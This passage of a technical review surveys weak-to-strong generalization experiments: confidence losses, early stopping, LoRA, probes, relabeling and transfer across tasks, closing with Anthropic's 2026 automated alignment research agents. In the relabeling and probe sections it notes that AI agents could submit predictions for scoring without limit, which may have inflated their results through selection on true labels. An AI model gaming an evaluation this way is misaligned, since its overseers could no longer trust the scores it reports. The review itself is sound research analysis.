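
EleutherAI also tried a slower kind of self-training. It had the trained student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process. Performance did not consistently improve over two rounds. The method had seemed to carry little risk, because a perfect copy of the first student would perform just as well as the first student.

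### The argument from model size

EleutherAI argues that its models were too close in size for the confidence loss to have a large effect. To place them on the original plot, it assumed that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that training text grows in proportion to parameters, which makes compute proportional to the square of model size. Llama 3 8B is 16 times as large as its supervisor, so by this estimate it used 256 times the compute. The confidence loss also made little difference in that part of the original plot.

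On this reading, the two studies' results are consistent, but the placement is rough because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, and developers often train small open models on far more text per parameter than the rule assumes. Llama 3 8B may therefore belong further along the plot, where the expected effect is larger.

Later comparisons rarely test a very wide gap between supervisor and student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), for example, uses the original confidence loss as a baseline, but it pairs a 1B Llama supervisor with an 8B student and a 0.5B Qwen supervisor with a 7B student.

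### One student with two supervisors

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives a more direct view of the gap because it trains the same student, Qwen-14B, on labels from two supervisors, GPT-2, which is far smaller than the student, and Qwen-1.8B, which is about an eighth of the student's size. The table gives the PGR on three datasets of questions about science (SciQ), short passages (BoolQ) and everyday situations (CosmosQA).

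| Training loss | SciQ, GPT-2 | BoolQ, GPT-2 | CosmosQA, GPT-2 | SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Product loss | 0.59 | −0.16 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Adaptive loss | 0.32 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Reverse KL | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
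| Jensen–Shannon | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The adaptive loss is a confidence loss with a weight that varies by example. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) describes the student as following either its own prediction or the supervisor's, depending on confidence. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric compromise between forward and reverse KL.

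The confidence loss did not help more when the size gap between supervisor and student was wider. Its average gain over plain training was about 0.02 with GPT-2, the smaller supervisor, and 0.10 with Qwen-1.8B. This fits poorly with the size-gap explanation, although the supervisors also differed in label quality. On SciQ, GPT-2 was right 64.7% of the time and Qwen-1.8B 83.8%.

The worst result was on BoolQ with GPT-2, where the student had little to gain from keeping its disagreements with the supervisor. The supervisor was 64.9% accurate and the plainly trained student 65.9%, so the student's corrections barely outnumbered its new errors. With the confidence loss, the student's accuracy fell to 62.2%, so its new errors outnumbered its corrections by 2.7% of the test items.

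Class imbalance may have contributed. About 62% of the answers in the original BoolQ are yes, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes balancing only multiple-choice datasets. If BoolQ stayed unbalanced, a model that always answered yes would have done about as well as the student with the confidence loss, and GPT-2's labels would have contained little information beyond the majority answer.

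Across the six columns, the confidence loss tended to help more where plain training had a higher PGR. The correlation is about 0.77, but it drops to about 0.5 without the BoolQ failure, and six points are too few to establish a trend. Still, chance variation in the plain results alone would tend to make the correlation negative, because an unluckily low baseline makes any gain over it look larger.

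The product loss did about as well as the confidence loss in five columns and clearly better in the sixth. On an isolated example, the product loss can only delay copying, so these results suggest that a delay may be enough over two epochs. They also suggest that some of the confidence loss's benefit may come from slower copying rather than from a permanent resting point.

Small differences in the table are weak evidence. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, the confidence loss's gain of 0.15 on SciQ comes from 1.4 points of accuracy, or 14 questions in a thousand. The experiments also used the defaults of OpenAI's released code, which differ somewhat from the published method. The paper's own method, which trains the student to predict whether it knows an answer, beat the confidence loss in all six columns. But the student learns to do this from true labels on another dataset, which the confidence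 loss does not use.

### Reverse losses

Reverse KL is the only alternative in the table that beat plain training in every column, though sometimes by very little.

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* tested reverse losses on two datasets of paired chatbot replies, where the model predicts which reply people preferred for harmlessness or for helpfulness. Each student trained for one epoch on 4,000 weakly labeled pairs, and the results are averages over three runs. Four sizes of GPT-2 gave six supervisor-student pairings, or 12 comparisons across the two datasets. Reverse KL did better than forward KL in all 12, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10.

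With four sizes of Pythia, another family of small open models, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance. The paper suggests that Pythia's supervisors were more capable, so their probabilities for wrong answers were less noisy. That explanation is hard to apply to a task with two options, where the probability of the right answer determines that of the wrong one. Another possibility is that the supervisors' most confident labels, which reverse losses rely on, were right more often in the GPT-2 family.

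In the same paper, the confidence loss improved slightly on plain training for GPT-2 models on the harmlessness data. Keeping the confidence term but replacing the ordinary cross-entropy on the weak label with reverse cross-entropy gave consistently better students. This is the most direct evidence that the two changes can be combined, but it comes from one dataset and models of at most about 1.5 billion parameters.

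This is a weak test of the confidence term because α was only 0.2. At that weight, and with the threshold at 0.5, the student can keep a yes on an isolated example only if the weak label is above 0.375. The term therefore helps the student keep its disagreements only when the supervisor is close to undecided. The researchers chose the low value because they trained in batches of 16 and wanted to limit the instability the term can cause within a batch.

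### Confidence without a supervisor

The auxiliary term assumes that the answers a student is confident about tend to be right. One way to test this is to remove the weak labels altogether. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, trained language models by reinforcement learning with no labels and no supervisor. A model writes out its reasoning and answer, and its reward is

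reward = −(1/T) · Σ H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, summed over the T tokens of the response. Responses written with more certainty earn more, whatever they conclude.

They trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each of five benchmarks: grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), three sets of competition problems (MATH500, AMC and AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). A model can lose points on such tests just by writing its answer in the wrong format, so they also trained models with a reward for correct formatting alone. Averaged over the six models, accuracy was:

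| Benchmark | Before training | Format reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.3% | 79.0% | 80.7% |
| MATH500 | 58.9% | 60.7% | 63.8% |
| AMC | 31.5% | 34.7% | 38.6% |
| AIME | 7.2% | 9.7% | 12.8% |
| GPQA | 23.5% | 29.1% | 31.9% |

The confidence reward outperformed the original model in all 30 combinations and the format reward in 25. In the other five, the difference from the format reward was less than one percentage point. On GPQA, formatting alone produced about two thirds of the gain.

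Only GSM8K had separate training and test questions. On the other benchmarks, the models trained on the test questions, without the answers, because the researchers wanted to adapt a model to the questions at hand. On GSM8K, the format reward slightly outperformed the confidence reward for three of the six models. Mistral-7B gained 9.9 points more from the confidence reward than from the format reward, but for the other five models the average difference was close to zero. The evidence that confidence training improves reasoning on new questions is therefore much weaker than it appears from the table.

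A comparison of rewards on Qwen2.5-7B separates the effect of confidence from the effect of training in general. The model's average accuracy over the five benchmarks was 50.2% before training. A reward decided by coin toss raised it to 52.8%, the same as the format reward, and the confidence reward raised it to 57.7%. About a third of the confidence reward's improvement therefore requires no information about the answers. A reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own responses raised accuracy to 55.9%, and the confidence reward's lead over it came entirely from AIME, which has 30 problems.

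Prabhudesai and colleagues tracked accuracy and confidence during two of the training runs, and the two rose together. This is weaker support than it looks, because training on confidence raises confidence in any case, and the curves would look the same if accuracy rose for some other reason.

They also measured, before training, how well confidence in different parts of a response predicted whether the response was correct. Confidence in the last part was much more informative than confidence in the first. Confidence in the final answer's tokens alone was a poor predictor, although the paper's introduction describes those tokens as especially informative. This matters for weak-to-strong training because a yes-or-no classifier writes no reasoning, so its confidence in the final answer is the only confidence available.

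If a model tends to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, the same training should make it less accurate. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time, and training makes it always give the answer it was more confident in. If that answer is right on 70 questions, accuracy rises from 50% to 70%. If it is right on only 30, accuracy falls to 30%. Confidence rises in both cases. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that overconfidence could make their method "fail catastrophically", but this did not happen on their benchmarks. A mild failure did occur in the colored-digit experiment described earlier, where self-training lowered accuracy when it started from a less accurate classifier.

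These experiments had no supervisor, so they provide no evidence about copying. They support the premise that current models' confidence is often informative about correctness, at least on mathematics and science questions the models can partly solve.

### Which explanations survive

The tests of the confidence loss differ in several ways at once:

| Test | Student's parameters relative to supervisor's | Largest α | Batch | Effect compared with plain training |
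|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, widest gap | About 3,000× (estimated from compute) | 0.75 | 32 | Median PGR up by about 0.55 |
| EleutherAI | 16× | 0.5 | 32 | Better on 16 of 21 datasets |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, GPT-2 | About 110× | 0.5 | 32 | PGR up on two datasets, down on one |
| *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Qwen-1.8B | 8× | 0.5 | 32 | PGR up on two datasets, unchanged on one |
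| *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* | Up to about 12× | 0.2 | 16 | Slight gain |

The size gap remains a plausible explanation for the original success, but it cannot be the only factor. The pair with an 8× gap gained about 0.15 on two datasets, while the pair with a 110× gap lost about 0.15 on one. The original study also does not isolate the effect of size, because its largest students trained with an α of 0.75 and all the others with 0.5.

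That difference in α could matter a lot. If the student answers yes and the supervisor gives yes a probability of only 0.05, an α of 0.5 makes the student's target 0.525, and a small push from related examples can change the answer to no. An α of 0.75 raises the target to 0.76, so changing the answer takes a much larger push. The effects in the table grow with α, from slight at 0.2 to very large at 0.75, but the models and tasks also change. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* tests the loss with maximum weights of 0.5 and 0.75, and with warm-ups lasting 20%, 50% or 100% of training. A grid like this can separate the effect of α from that of student size, provided the same students are trained at every setting.

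Class balancing looks like a minor factor on balanced data. Burns and colleagues found that their balancing threshold made little or no difference for most model pairs and datasets, but helped significantly in a few. They also got negative results from the squared-distance and entropy terms when the classes were highly unbalanced. Balancing could explain an isolated failure such as the one on BoolQ, but probably not the difference between a PGR gain of 0.55 and almost none.

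Batch size is also unlikely to explain much. On balanced data, when every batch is split in half, a student that ranks examples perfectly still gets the wrong rounded answer on about 7% of examples in batches of 32 and 10% in batches of 16. Batch size may have mattered more indirectly, by leading one group of researchers to choose a much lower α.

The explanation that best fits the results is the student's starting accuracy, meaning how often it is right when it disagrees with the supervisor at the point where α becomes large. The largest GPT-4-family students were well placed to start with high accuracy. On seven of the datasets, Burns and colleagues found that such models did very well when shown only five correctly labeled examples in the prompt, whereas most smaller models did poorly. In the paper's own experiments, though not in the released code, each student's classification layer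 also started from the weights the model already used for the tokens "0" and "1", which may have let the student start from what it already knew.

None of these comparisons measures that quantity directly. To measure it, one could fix a student and a set of weak labels, record the student's accuracy on the examples where it disagrees with those labels at the end of the warm-up, and then continue training with several values of α. If starting accuracy is the right explanation, a high α should help on datasets where the student is right in more than half of those disagreements and hurt on the others, regardless of the gap between the two models.

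## Benchmark tests of early stopping, restricted heads and regularization

Students trained on weak labels often lose accuracy late in training. Stopping at the right moment would help, but finding that moment requires true labels. Other limits on the student have done less well on benchmarks. Linear heads usually do worse than full finetuning, which adjusts all the model's weights, and standard regularizers have made little difference.

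### What the right stopping point is worth

Burns and colleagues scored students against true labels throughout training and compared each student's best checkpoint with its last. PGR was about 0.05 higher at the best checkpoint in reward modeling and about 0.15 higher on the language tasks. On the language tasks, the best checkpoint also beat the one chosen with held-out weak labels by about 0.10.

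Elsewhere the paper gives the advantage over weak-label stopping as 0.15 rather than 0.10. The figures differ because the 0.10 comes from medians over all supervisor-student pairs, while the 0.15 comes only from pairs with a large gap in compute, where overfitting to the weak labels is worst.

All of these figures are slightly generous, as the researchers acknowledge, because the best of many noisy measurements is usually a lucky one. This matters most for the smallest gain. If supervisor and ceiling are 10 points of accuracy apart, a PGR gain of 0.05 is half a point, while an accuracy of 70% measured on 5,000 items has a standard error of 0.65 points. (Checkpoints scored on the same items share much of that error, so the inflation is probably smaller than this suggests.)

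Burns and colleagues call using true labels to decide when to stop training "cheating", because the experiment is meant to model a situation where nobody has them. A developer with plenty of true labels could train on them instead. A small trusted set could still help to choose among checkpoints, and EleutherAI argues that supervising superhuman models will require a validation set more reliable than ordinary human judgment.

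Weak labels are always available, but choosing the stopping point with them rewards copying. Suppose the supervisor labels 700 of 1,000 validation items correctly, and a student passes through these two checkpoints:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor errors corrected | 180 | 120 |
| New errors introduced | 60 | 40 |
| Correct answers | 820 | 780 |
| Same answer as the supervisor | 760 | 840 |

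Weak-label stopping picks the later checkpoint, which is less accurate. It would prefer a perfect copy of the supervisor to either.

The rule still beats training to the end, by about 0.05 if we subtract one reported gain from the other. This is probably because it detects ordinary overfitting, which makes a student worse at predicting both held-out weak labels and true labels. But a copyable error appears in both the training and held-out weak labels, so learning it improves the validation score.

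Early stopping also cannot get a student past its supervisor if the student's starting weights are poorly aligned with the truth. In 2,000-step simulations, *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* found that students with well-aligned starting weights soon beat the supervisor, then drifted slowly back towards its error. A student with a starting correlation of only 0.1 never beat the supervisor.

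### Overlap with the confidence loss

For pairs with a large gap, stopping based on true labels beats stopping based on weak labels by 0.15 under plain training, but by only about 0.05 with the confidence loss. This suggests that the two defenses prevent some of the same errors that the student would otherwise learn late in training. Once α is large, the student's answers change less, so further training does less damage.

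Part of the drop may reflect less room for improvement. At the widest gap, the median PGR was about 0.25 with plain training and 0.8 with the confidence loss. If those figures are typical of large-gap pairs, perfect stopping would remove about a fifth of the remaining shortfall with plain training and a quarter with the confidence loss.

By the same figures, early stopping could not replace the confidence loss. Adding 0.15 to 0.25 gives a PGR of 0.40, half of what the confidence loss achieved without using true labels to decide when to stop. Most of the confidence loss's gain at that gap must therefore come from making students more accurate than they are at any point in plain training, rather than from preventing a late decline.

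In reward modeling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without any preference labels. PGR was about 0.1 with plain training. The extra text training raised it by 0.1 to 0.2, and adding true-label stopping brought it to between 0.3 and 0.4. The two gains are roughly additive, so the text training probably helps in some way other than preventing late copying, perhaps by making the task more prominent in the student's representation.

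### Regularizers that made no difference

If late copying costs a student this much, a good regularizer should recover some of the loss. Burns and colleagues tried several in preliminary experiments and found no significant improvement over plain finetuning from any of these:

- stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step
- dropout, which switches off random units during training
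- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts how the weight matrices can change, at several ranks
- training a linear probe first and then all the layers, so that a poor initial head does not damage the pretrained representation
- a running average of the weights over the course of training

They caution that they did not tune each method optimally, and that their students tended to be bad at imitating weak labels anyway, so regularization had less imitation to prevent. This can be only part of the explanation, because the early-stopping results show that their plainly trained students had room to improve.

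Weight decay may have failed because it differs from the ridge penalty in the spectral-filter theory. In the theory, the trainable weights start at zero, so pulling them towards zero has much the same effect as stopping early. In full finetuning, the weights start at their pretrained values, and early stopping keeps them near those values. Ordinary weight decay instead pulls them towards zero, away from what the model learned in pretraining. A penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights would be closer to the theory's ridge penalty.

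Two other negative results are relevant to the theory. When the researchers added random noise to the weak labels, students reproduced the labels less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. Reducing copying is therefore not enough unless the student also corrects more of the supervisor's errors. The researchers also had the student rephrase its inputs and penalized it for answering the two versions differently. The expansion theories give a reason to expect this to help, but it didn't on the datasets they tried. The rephrasings may not have connected wrongly labeled inputs to correctly labeled ones, which those theories require.

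### Why a low rank may not prevent copying

LoRA leaves each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and learns a change to it:

W + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The restriction is less severe than these figures suggest, because the rank limits only how many directions the change can use, and training can use them for whatever lowers the loss most. A systematic error that depends on a single feature, such as the length of the prompt, might need only one or two directions.

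*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) derives a best rank for a different problem, corrupted labels that the student has to memorize one by one. With n examples in d dimensions and a share η of corrupted labels, the error has a part that falls with rank as r^(−2a), because a higher rank can express more of the true function, and a part that grows as ηrd/n, because it can also memorize more corrupted labels. The paper puts a between 1 and 2 for typical language and vision tasks. Balancing the two parts gives

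best rank ∝ (n / ηd)^(1/(2a + 1))

With a = 1, raising the corrupted share from 10% to 30% lowers the best rank by about 31%. In the formula, the best rank also rises with the number of examples, because memorized random errors then matter less. For copyable errors, raising the rank would be a mistake, because more examples don't make those errors matter less and a higher rank gives the student more capacity to learn them.

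More recent weak-to-strong experiments have tended to fix such settings in advance. EleutherAI used LoRA at rank 8 in all its runs and chose the stopping point with weak labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trained linear heads on frozen models for one epoch to limit overfitting. These choices may well have helped, but measuring how much would require comparing them with other ranks, training lengths and choices of frozen layers on the same weak labels.

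### What linear probes can and cannot reach

A linear probe restricts the student much more than LoRA does, since it leaves the whole pretrained model unchanged. Burns and colleagues measured what this costs by training with true labels, which removes copying from the comparison. Averaged over a subset of their language tasks, test accuracy was:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on true labels | 72% |
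| Finetuning on weak labels, then a probe on true labels | 78% |
| Finetuning on true labels | 82% |

The probe on the original model is 10 points behind full finetuning, although neither was trained on wrong labels. The misfit inequality's assumption that the head can express the truth most likely fails here, as Mulgund and Pabbaraju suspected in their own experiments. A shortage of labels could explain some of the gap, because a probe with thousands of inputs can also overfit. But the gap shrinks to 4 points when the representation changes, so the representation causes at least a large part of it.

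A restricted head helps only if copying the supervisor's errors lowers the finetuned student's accuracy by more than the restriction lowers the probe's. Suppose weak labels reduce a finetuned student's accuracy from 82% to 75%, while a probe that filtered out every supervisor error would still reach only 72%. The finetuned student would then be the better choice. Burns and colleagues found similar trends for weakly supervised probes and finetuning, but finetuning gave better results.

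PGR can obscure how much accuracy is lost by training only a probe, because studies of probes usually compute it with a ceiling that is itself a probe. If the supervisor is 60% accurate and a weakly supervised probe is 69% accurate, the probe's PGR is 9/12, or 0.75, against a probe ceiling of 72%, but only 9/22, or 0.41, against an unrestricted model's ceiling of 82%.

The AlexNet experiment described at the start has this limitation. Its students and ceiling models were all linear probes on frozen DINO features, so the PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42 do not reflect the performance lost to the restriction. The students trained on 40,000 images and were tested on another 10,000. The results show that a restricted head can learn a good deal from a weak supervisor, but the experiment had no fully finetuned student for comparison, so it is unclear whether the restriction reduced copying.

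### A diagnosis of where the errors sit

The 78% figure shows that finetuning on weak labels made the truth easier to read from the student's last layer with a linear probe. The probe is also more accurate than the student's own answers, so the supervisor's errors damaged those answers more than the student's representation. Burns and colleagues compare this to Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that models trained on biased labels can give very biased answers and still represent the right concept well.

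This is only a diagnosis, because the probe needs true labels. A developer who had them could finetune on them directly and reach 82%.

Burns and colleagues suggest a version that could work without true labels, in which finetuning on weak labels first makes the concept more linear and a probe-based method then extracts it. But this finetuning probably makes the supervisor's errors more linear too, since it trains the last layer to make the weak label easy to read. A second probe fitted to the same weak labels would then likely find the supervisor's answer again. Finding the truth instead would require some other criterion, such as consistency between related answers.

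*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* provides further evidence that readability matters. It trained weakly supervised heads on 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, using preference data for harmlessness and helpfulness. The supervisors came from the one-billion-parameter models in each family. On the helpfulness data, students failed to beat their supervisors at the earliest checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, then improved and leveled off at later ones.

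For Pythia on the harmlessness data, a checkpoint's probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in its weakly supervised accuracy. Across the study, probe accuracy was also a better predictor than pretraining loss. The strong correlation is not surprising, because probe accuracy and weakly supervised accuracy both use a linear readout of the same frozen model. It supports the claim that a linear student needs the correct answers to be readable from the model's representations, but it does not test whether the head avoids copying the supervisor's errors.

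### Probes fitted to weak labels

EleutherAI tested whether probes could filter out errors. It fitted two kinds of probe to the weak labels, using activations from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B. One was a logistic regression with a ridge penalty. The other was a nearest-neighbor probe, which gives each input the average weak label of the 50 training examples with the most similar activations.

EleutherAI used these probes to answer test questions directly, to relabel the training data for a new student, and to find the 10% of weak labels that the probe disagreed with most, which it removed before training the student. All three methods did poorly compared with ordinary training, although probes occasionally beat the finetuned student on individual datasets. On some datasets their PGR was so low that EleutherAI left the points off its graph.

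Stronger regularization did not help either. Averaging over more than 50 neighbors makes a probe less sensitive to individual labels and should remove isolated errors. Results improved on a few datasets as the number of neighbors grew, but got steadily worse on most, which suggests that averaging removed correct distinctions faster than errors. Middle layers worked slightly better than early or late ones, and no combination of settings was obviously better than the original.

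The comparison was also demanding because the finetuned student already had a low-rank restriction and early stopping on weak labels. Retraining the probe on true labels would show whether it failed because the truth was not readable from the middle layer or because the probe copied the supervisor.

Wen and colleagues report a much better result using probes only to select training data. A team of AI agents developed the method by proposing and testing ideas on the chat-preference dataset mentioned earlier. An example scores high if a logistic probe can predict its weak label from the student's frozen embedding and its neighbors have the same label. Examples in densely populated regions and those on which the supervisor is moderately uncertain also score higher. The full student then trains on the top-scoring half of the data and reaches a PGR of 0.75, compared with 0.23 for the best method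 the human researchers tuned.

This kind of selection should remove isolated mistakes but keep many that the student can learn to copy. If the supervisor mislabels every long reply and the student's embedding encodes length, a probe can predict those wrong labels, and neighboring examples will share them. The high PGR may mean that few of the supervisor's errors on this dataset were like this. Selection by true labels may also have contributed, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit.

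### Relabeling the training data

Relabeling gives the student's own predictions more influence without restricting the student. EleutherAI tried two rounds of it, described earlier, and found no consistent gain. Its researchers also note that over many rounds the student could converge on whatever function is most prominent to it, even if that function is unrelated to the task.

The agents of Wen and colleagues got a PGR of 0.78 from two rounds of a more elaborate version of relabeling. The method estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong on each example, partly from the supervisor's confidence and whether the untrained student's prediction matches the weak label. It then combines the weak label with the student's prediction, weighting each by its estimated reliability, trains a student on the result and repeats the calculation. Unlike plain relabeling, this gives the student's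 prediction more weight where the supervisor seems unreliable. The same caution about scoring against true labels applies.

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied relabeling to mathematics problems with open answers. The supervisor answered each question ten times, and the student trained only on questions where enough of the answers agreed. They then had the trained student answer the discarded questions, again kept only consistent answers, and trained a fresh copy of the student on both sets. The supervisors had 7 or 8 billion parameters and the students 67 or 70 billion.

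| Student and benchmark | Plain training | Filtering only | Filtering and relabeling | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 27.2% | 34.4% | 35.2% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% | 19.6% |

The ceilings and the 27.2% figure follow from the reported accuracies and PGRs. The paper gives 18.2% instead of 27.2%, but 18.2% is inconsistent with its reported PGR of 0.36.

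Nearly all of the improvement comes from filtering. Relabeling added between 0.6 and 1.8 points, and on MATH, which has 500 test questions, the gain was three or four more correct answers. The figures are also the best results from several filtering thresholds, so they may include some luck.

Three of the four students finished above their ceiling. Removing errors could not explain this if true labels were the best possible training data. One possible reason is that the supervisors were chat models, and their written reasoning was better training material than the benchmarks' own solutions.

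Stricter filtering thresholds also lowered the average difficulty of the remaining MATH questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and past a certain point the students got worse. Relabeling brought back some of the harder questions.

Burns and colleagues had much less success with filtering on their language tasks and chess puzzles. Keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. The type of answer may explain some of the difference. When a model makes accidental mistakes on an open mathematics problem, it tends to reach a different wrong number each time, so agreement among ten attempts is good evidence that the answer is right. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, which a supervisor with a systematic bias can give every time.

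## Whether gains carry over to other tasks, stronger students and production models

A method that recovers most of the performance gap on one benchmark may recover little on another task or with a different student. Burns and colleagues tested their methods on the language datasets, reward modeling and chess puzzles, in which the model has to name the best first move. No method worked on all three.

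### How results varied by task

| | Language datasets | Chess puzzles | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR with plain training | Often above 0.5 for the largest students | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 across some small gaps | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |
| As the student gets larger | PGR rises | PGR falls | PGR stays roughly constant |
| Chain of intermediate models | Small gain | Clear gain | No gain |
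| Confidence loss | Large gain across wide gaps | Not reported | Not reported |

PGR can fall even when students become more accurate. If the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, a student that solves 28% with a ceiling of 40% has a PGR of 0.4, while a larger student that solves 32% with a ceiling of 60% has a PGR of 0.3. In chess, however, the larger students were often no more accurate. With the smallest supervisors, accuracy hardly changed with student size, and elsewhere it may have declined.

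Some large chess students also did worse than the same models with no puzzle training. The models had seen games by fairly strong players in pretraining, so they could already solve some puzzles, and training on the weak labels made them worse at it. A defense against copying should therefore have had some existing ability to preserve.

Training also differed between the tasks. Chess students trained for five epochs without early stopping, while language students trained for at most two, with early stopping based on held-out weak labels. Some of the difference in PGR may therefore come from the training procedure. Similarly, the successful chess chain, which placed two intermediate models between supervisor and student, used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles at each step, so some of its gain may come from the new data.

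Later work suggests that chess is not inherently unsuited to weak supervision. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a student only on the weak labels that a learned scoring function rates as trustworthy, and reports performance close to that of training on true labels for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and chess puzzles. This method selects data, so its success does not show that a confidence loss or a restriction on the student would also work across tasks.

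### Why larger students copied fewer errors

Under plain training, larger students agreed less with their supervisors on all three kinds of task. On the language datasets, this trend was especially strong on items the supervisor got wrong, and it also appeared when Burns and colleagues measured cross-entropy instead of agreement. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least from limited data.

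A simpler reading is that larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors because they knew more of the answers. On a yes-or-no task, agreeing with a wrong supervisor means being wrong, so lower agreement on those items only means that larger students corrected more errors. This result doesn't show that they would be worse at copying if copying were easy, and the experiment with weak labels in the prompt suggests that they would not be.

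The finding is compatible with the late decline described earlier, which was worst when the student was much larger than its supervisor. Shi and colleagues attribute such overfitting to the ability of strong models to fit whatever labels they receive. Suppose a supervisor makes 300 errors. A small student corrects 100 of them at its best and 95 at the end of training, while a large student corrects 220 at its best and 170 at the end. The large student learns 50 of the supervisor's errors late in training, compared with 5 for the small student, but it still ends up sharing fewer of them (130, compared with 205).

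The trend looks weaker in *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), where student-supervisor agreement under plain training fell only from 0.90 for small students to 0.87 for large ones. With a method the paper calls bootstrapping, it fell from 0.88 to 0.75. These figures cover all test items, so they don't show how much of the change came from students correcting the supervisor's errors.

It probably matters more how different the two models are than how large the student is. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures the similarity of two models as

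κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracy would agree if they were independent. The full measure uses the models' probabilities, but the idea is easier to see with yes-or-no answers. Two models that are each right on 80 of 100 items would agree on 68 by chance. If they actually agree on 84, κ is (84 − 68)/(100 − 68), or 0.5, and they share 12 errors instead of the expected four.

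Across the study's 12 supervisor-student pairs, students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisor before training. The study also found that the mistakes of widely used language models become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, a future supervisor and student may share many errors before training. On those items, the student would have no correct answer for a confidence loss to preserve, and stopping early would not supply one.

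### Two differences from human supervision

Burns and colleagues warn that their setup differs from the situation it models in two main ways, both of which probably make today's results look too good.

First, future models trained on human text will probably predict people much better than these students could predict small models. This would make their supervisors easier to copy, which would lower the PGR of plain training and probably of the confidence loss too. Regularization, which made little difference to these students, might then help more.

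The second is the pretraining leakage described earlier. The students had very likely seen simple science questions like those in SciQ, in some form, before they were trained on any weak labels. Leakage raises PGR even if it adds equally to the accuracy of the student and its ceiling. With a supervisor at 60%, a student at 66% and a ceiling of 80%, PGR is 6/20, or 0.30. If leakage adds 5 points to the student and the ceiling but nothing to the supervisor, PGR becomes 11/25, or 0.44.

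Leakage should especially inflate the measured gains from the confidence loss, because that method depends on the student's answers being good by the time α is large. If nobody has written down a correct answer to a question, the student's early answer might be the usual human mistake, and the loss would then reinforce it.

The AlexNet experiment was partly a response to this worry. Its students had seen no class labels in pretraining and still recovered about half the gap. This is some evidence that weak supervision can elicit knowledge that was never stated explicitly in the student's pretraining data, but the students were linear probes, and the experiment did not use a confidence loss.

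A closer test would use human labels on a task where models are better than people. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a suitable task, judging which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators' labels were right on only 60% of the test examples and 53.8% of the training examples. Training students on labels like these could show whether a model that has read a lot of human writing is quicker to learn human mistakes.

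Canavan and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmarks also usually have balanced classes and contain only questions with a definite answer. But in a real search for malicious commands, 99% of the commands might be safe, and some political questions have no objectively right answer. All the elicitation methods they tested did significantly worse when they removed such features. Those methods don't train on weak labels for the task itself, so the results are only indirect evidence about weak-to-strong training, but the original confidence loss was also developed on balanced data.

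### The automated search of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported an attempt to automate the search for better methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarizes it, and the paper by Wen and colleagues cited earlier is the technical write-up. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

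The two human researchers tuned four methods over seven days:

- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the labels the supervisor was confident about
- unsupervised elicitation based on the student's untrained answers
- training the student by reinforcement learning to write critiques that help the supervisor

Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after working in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000.

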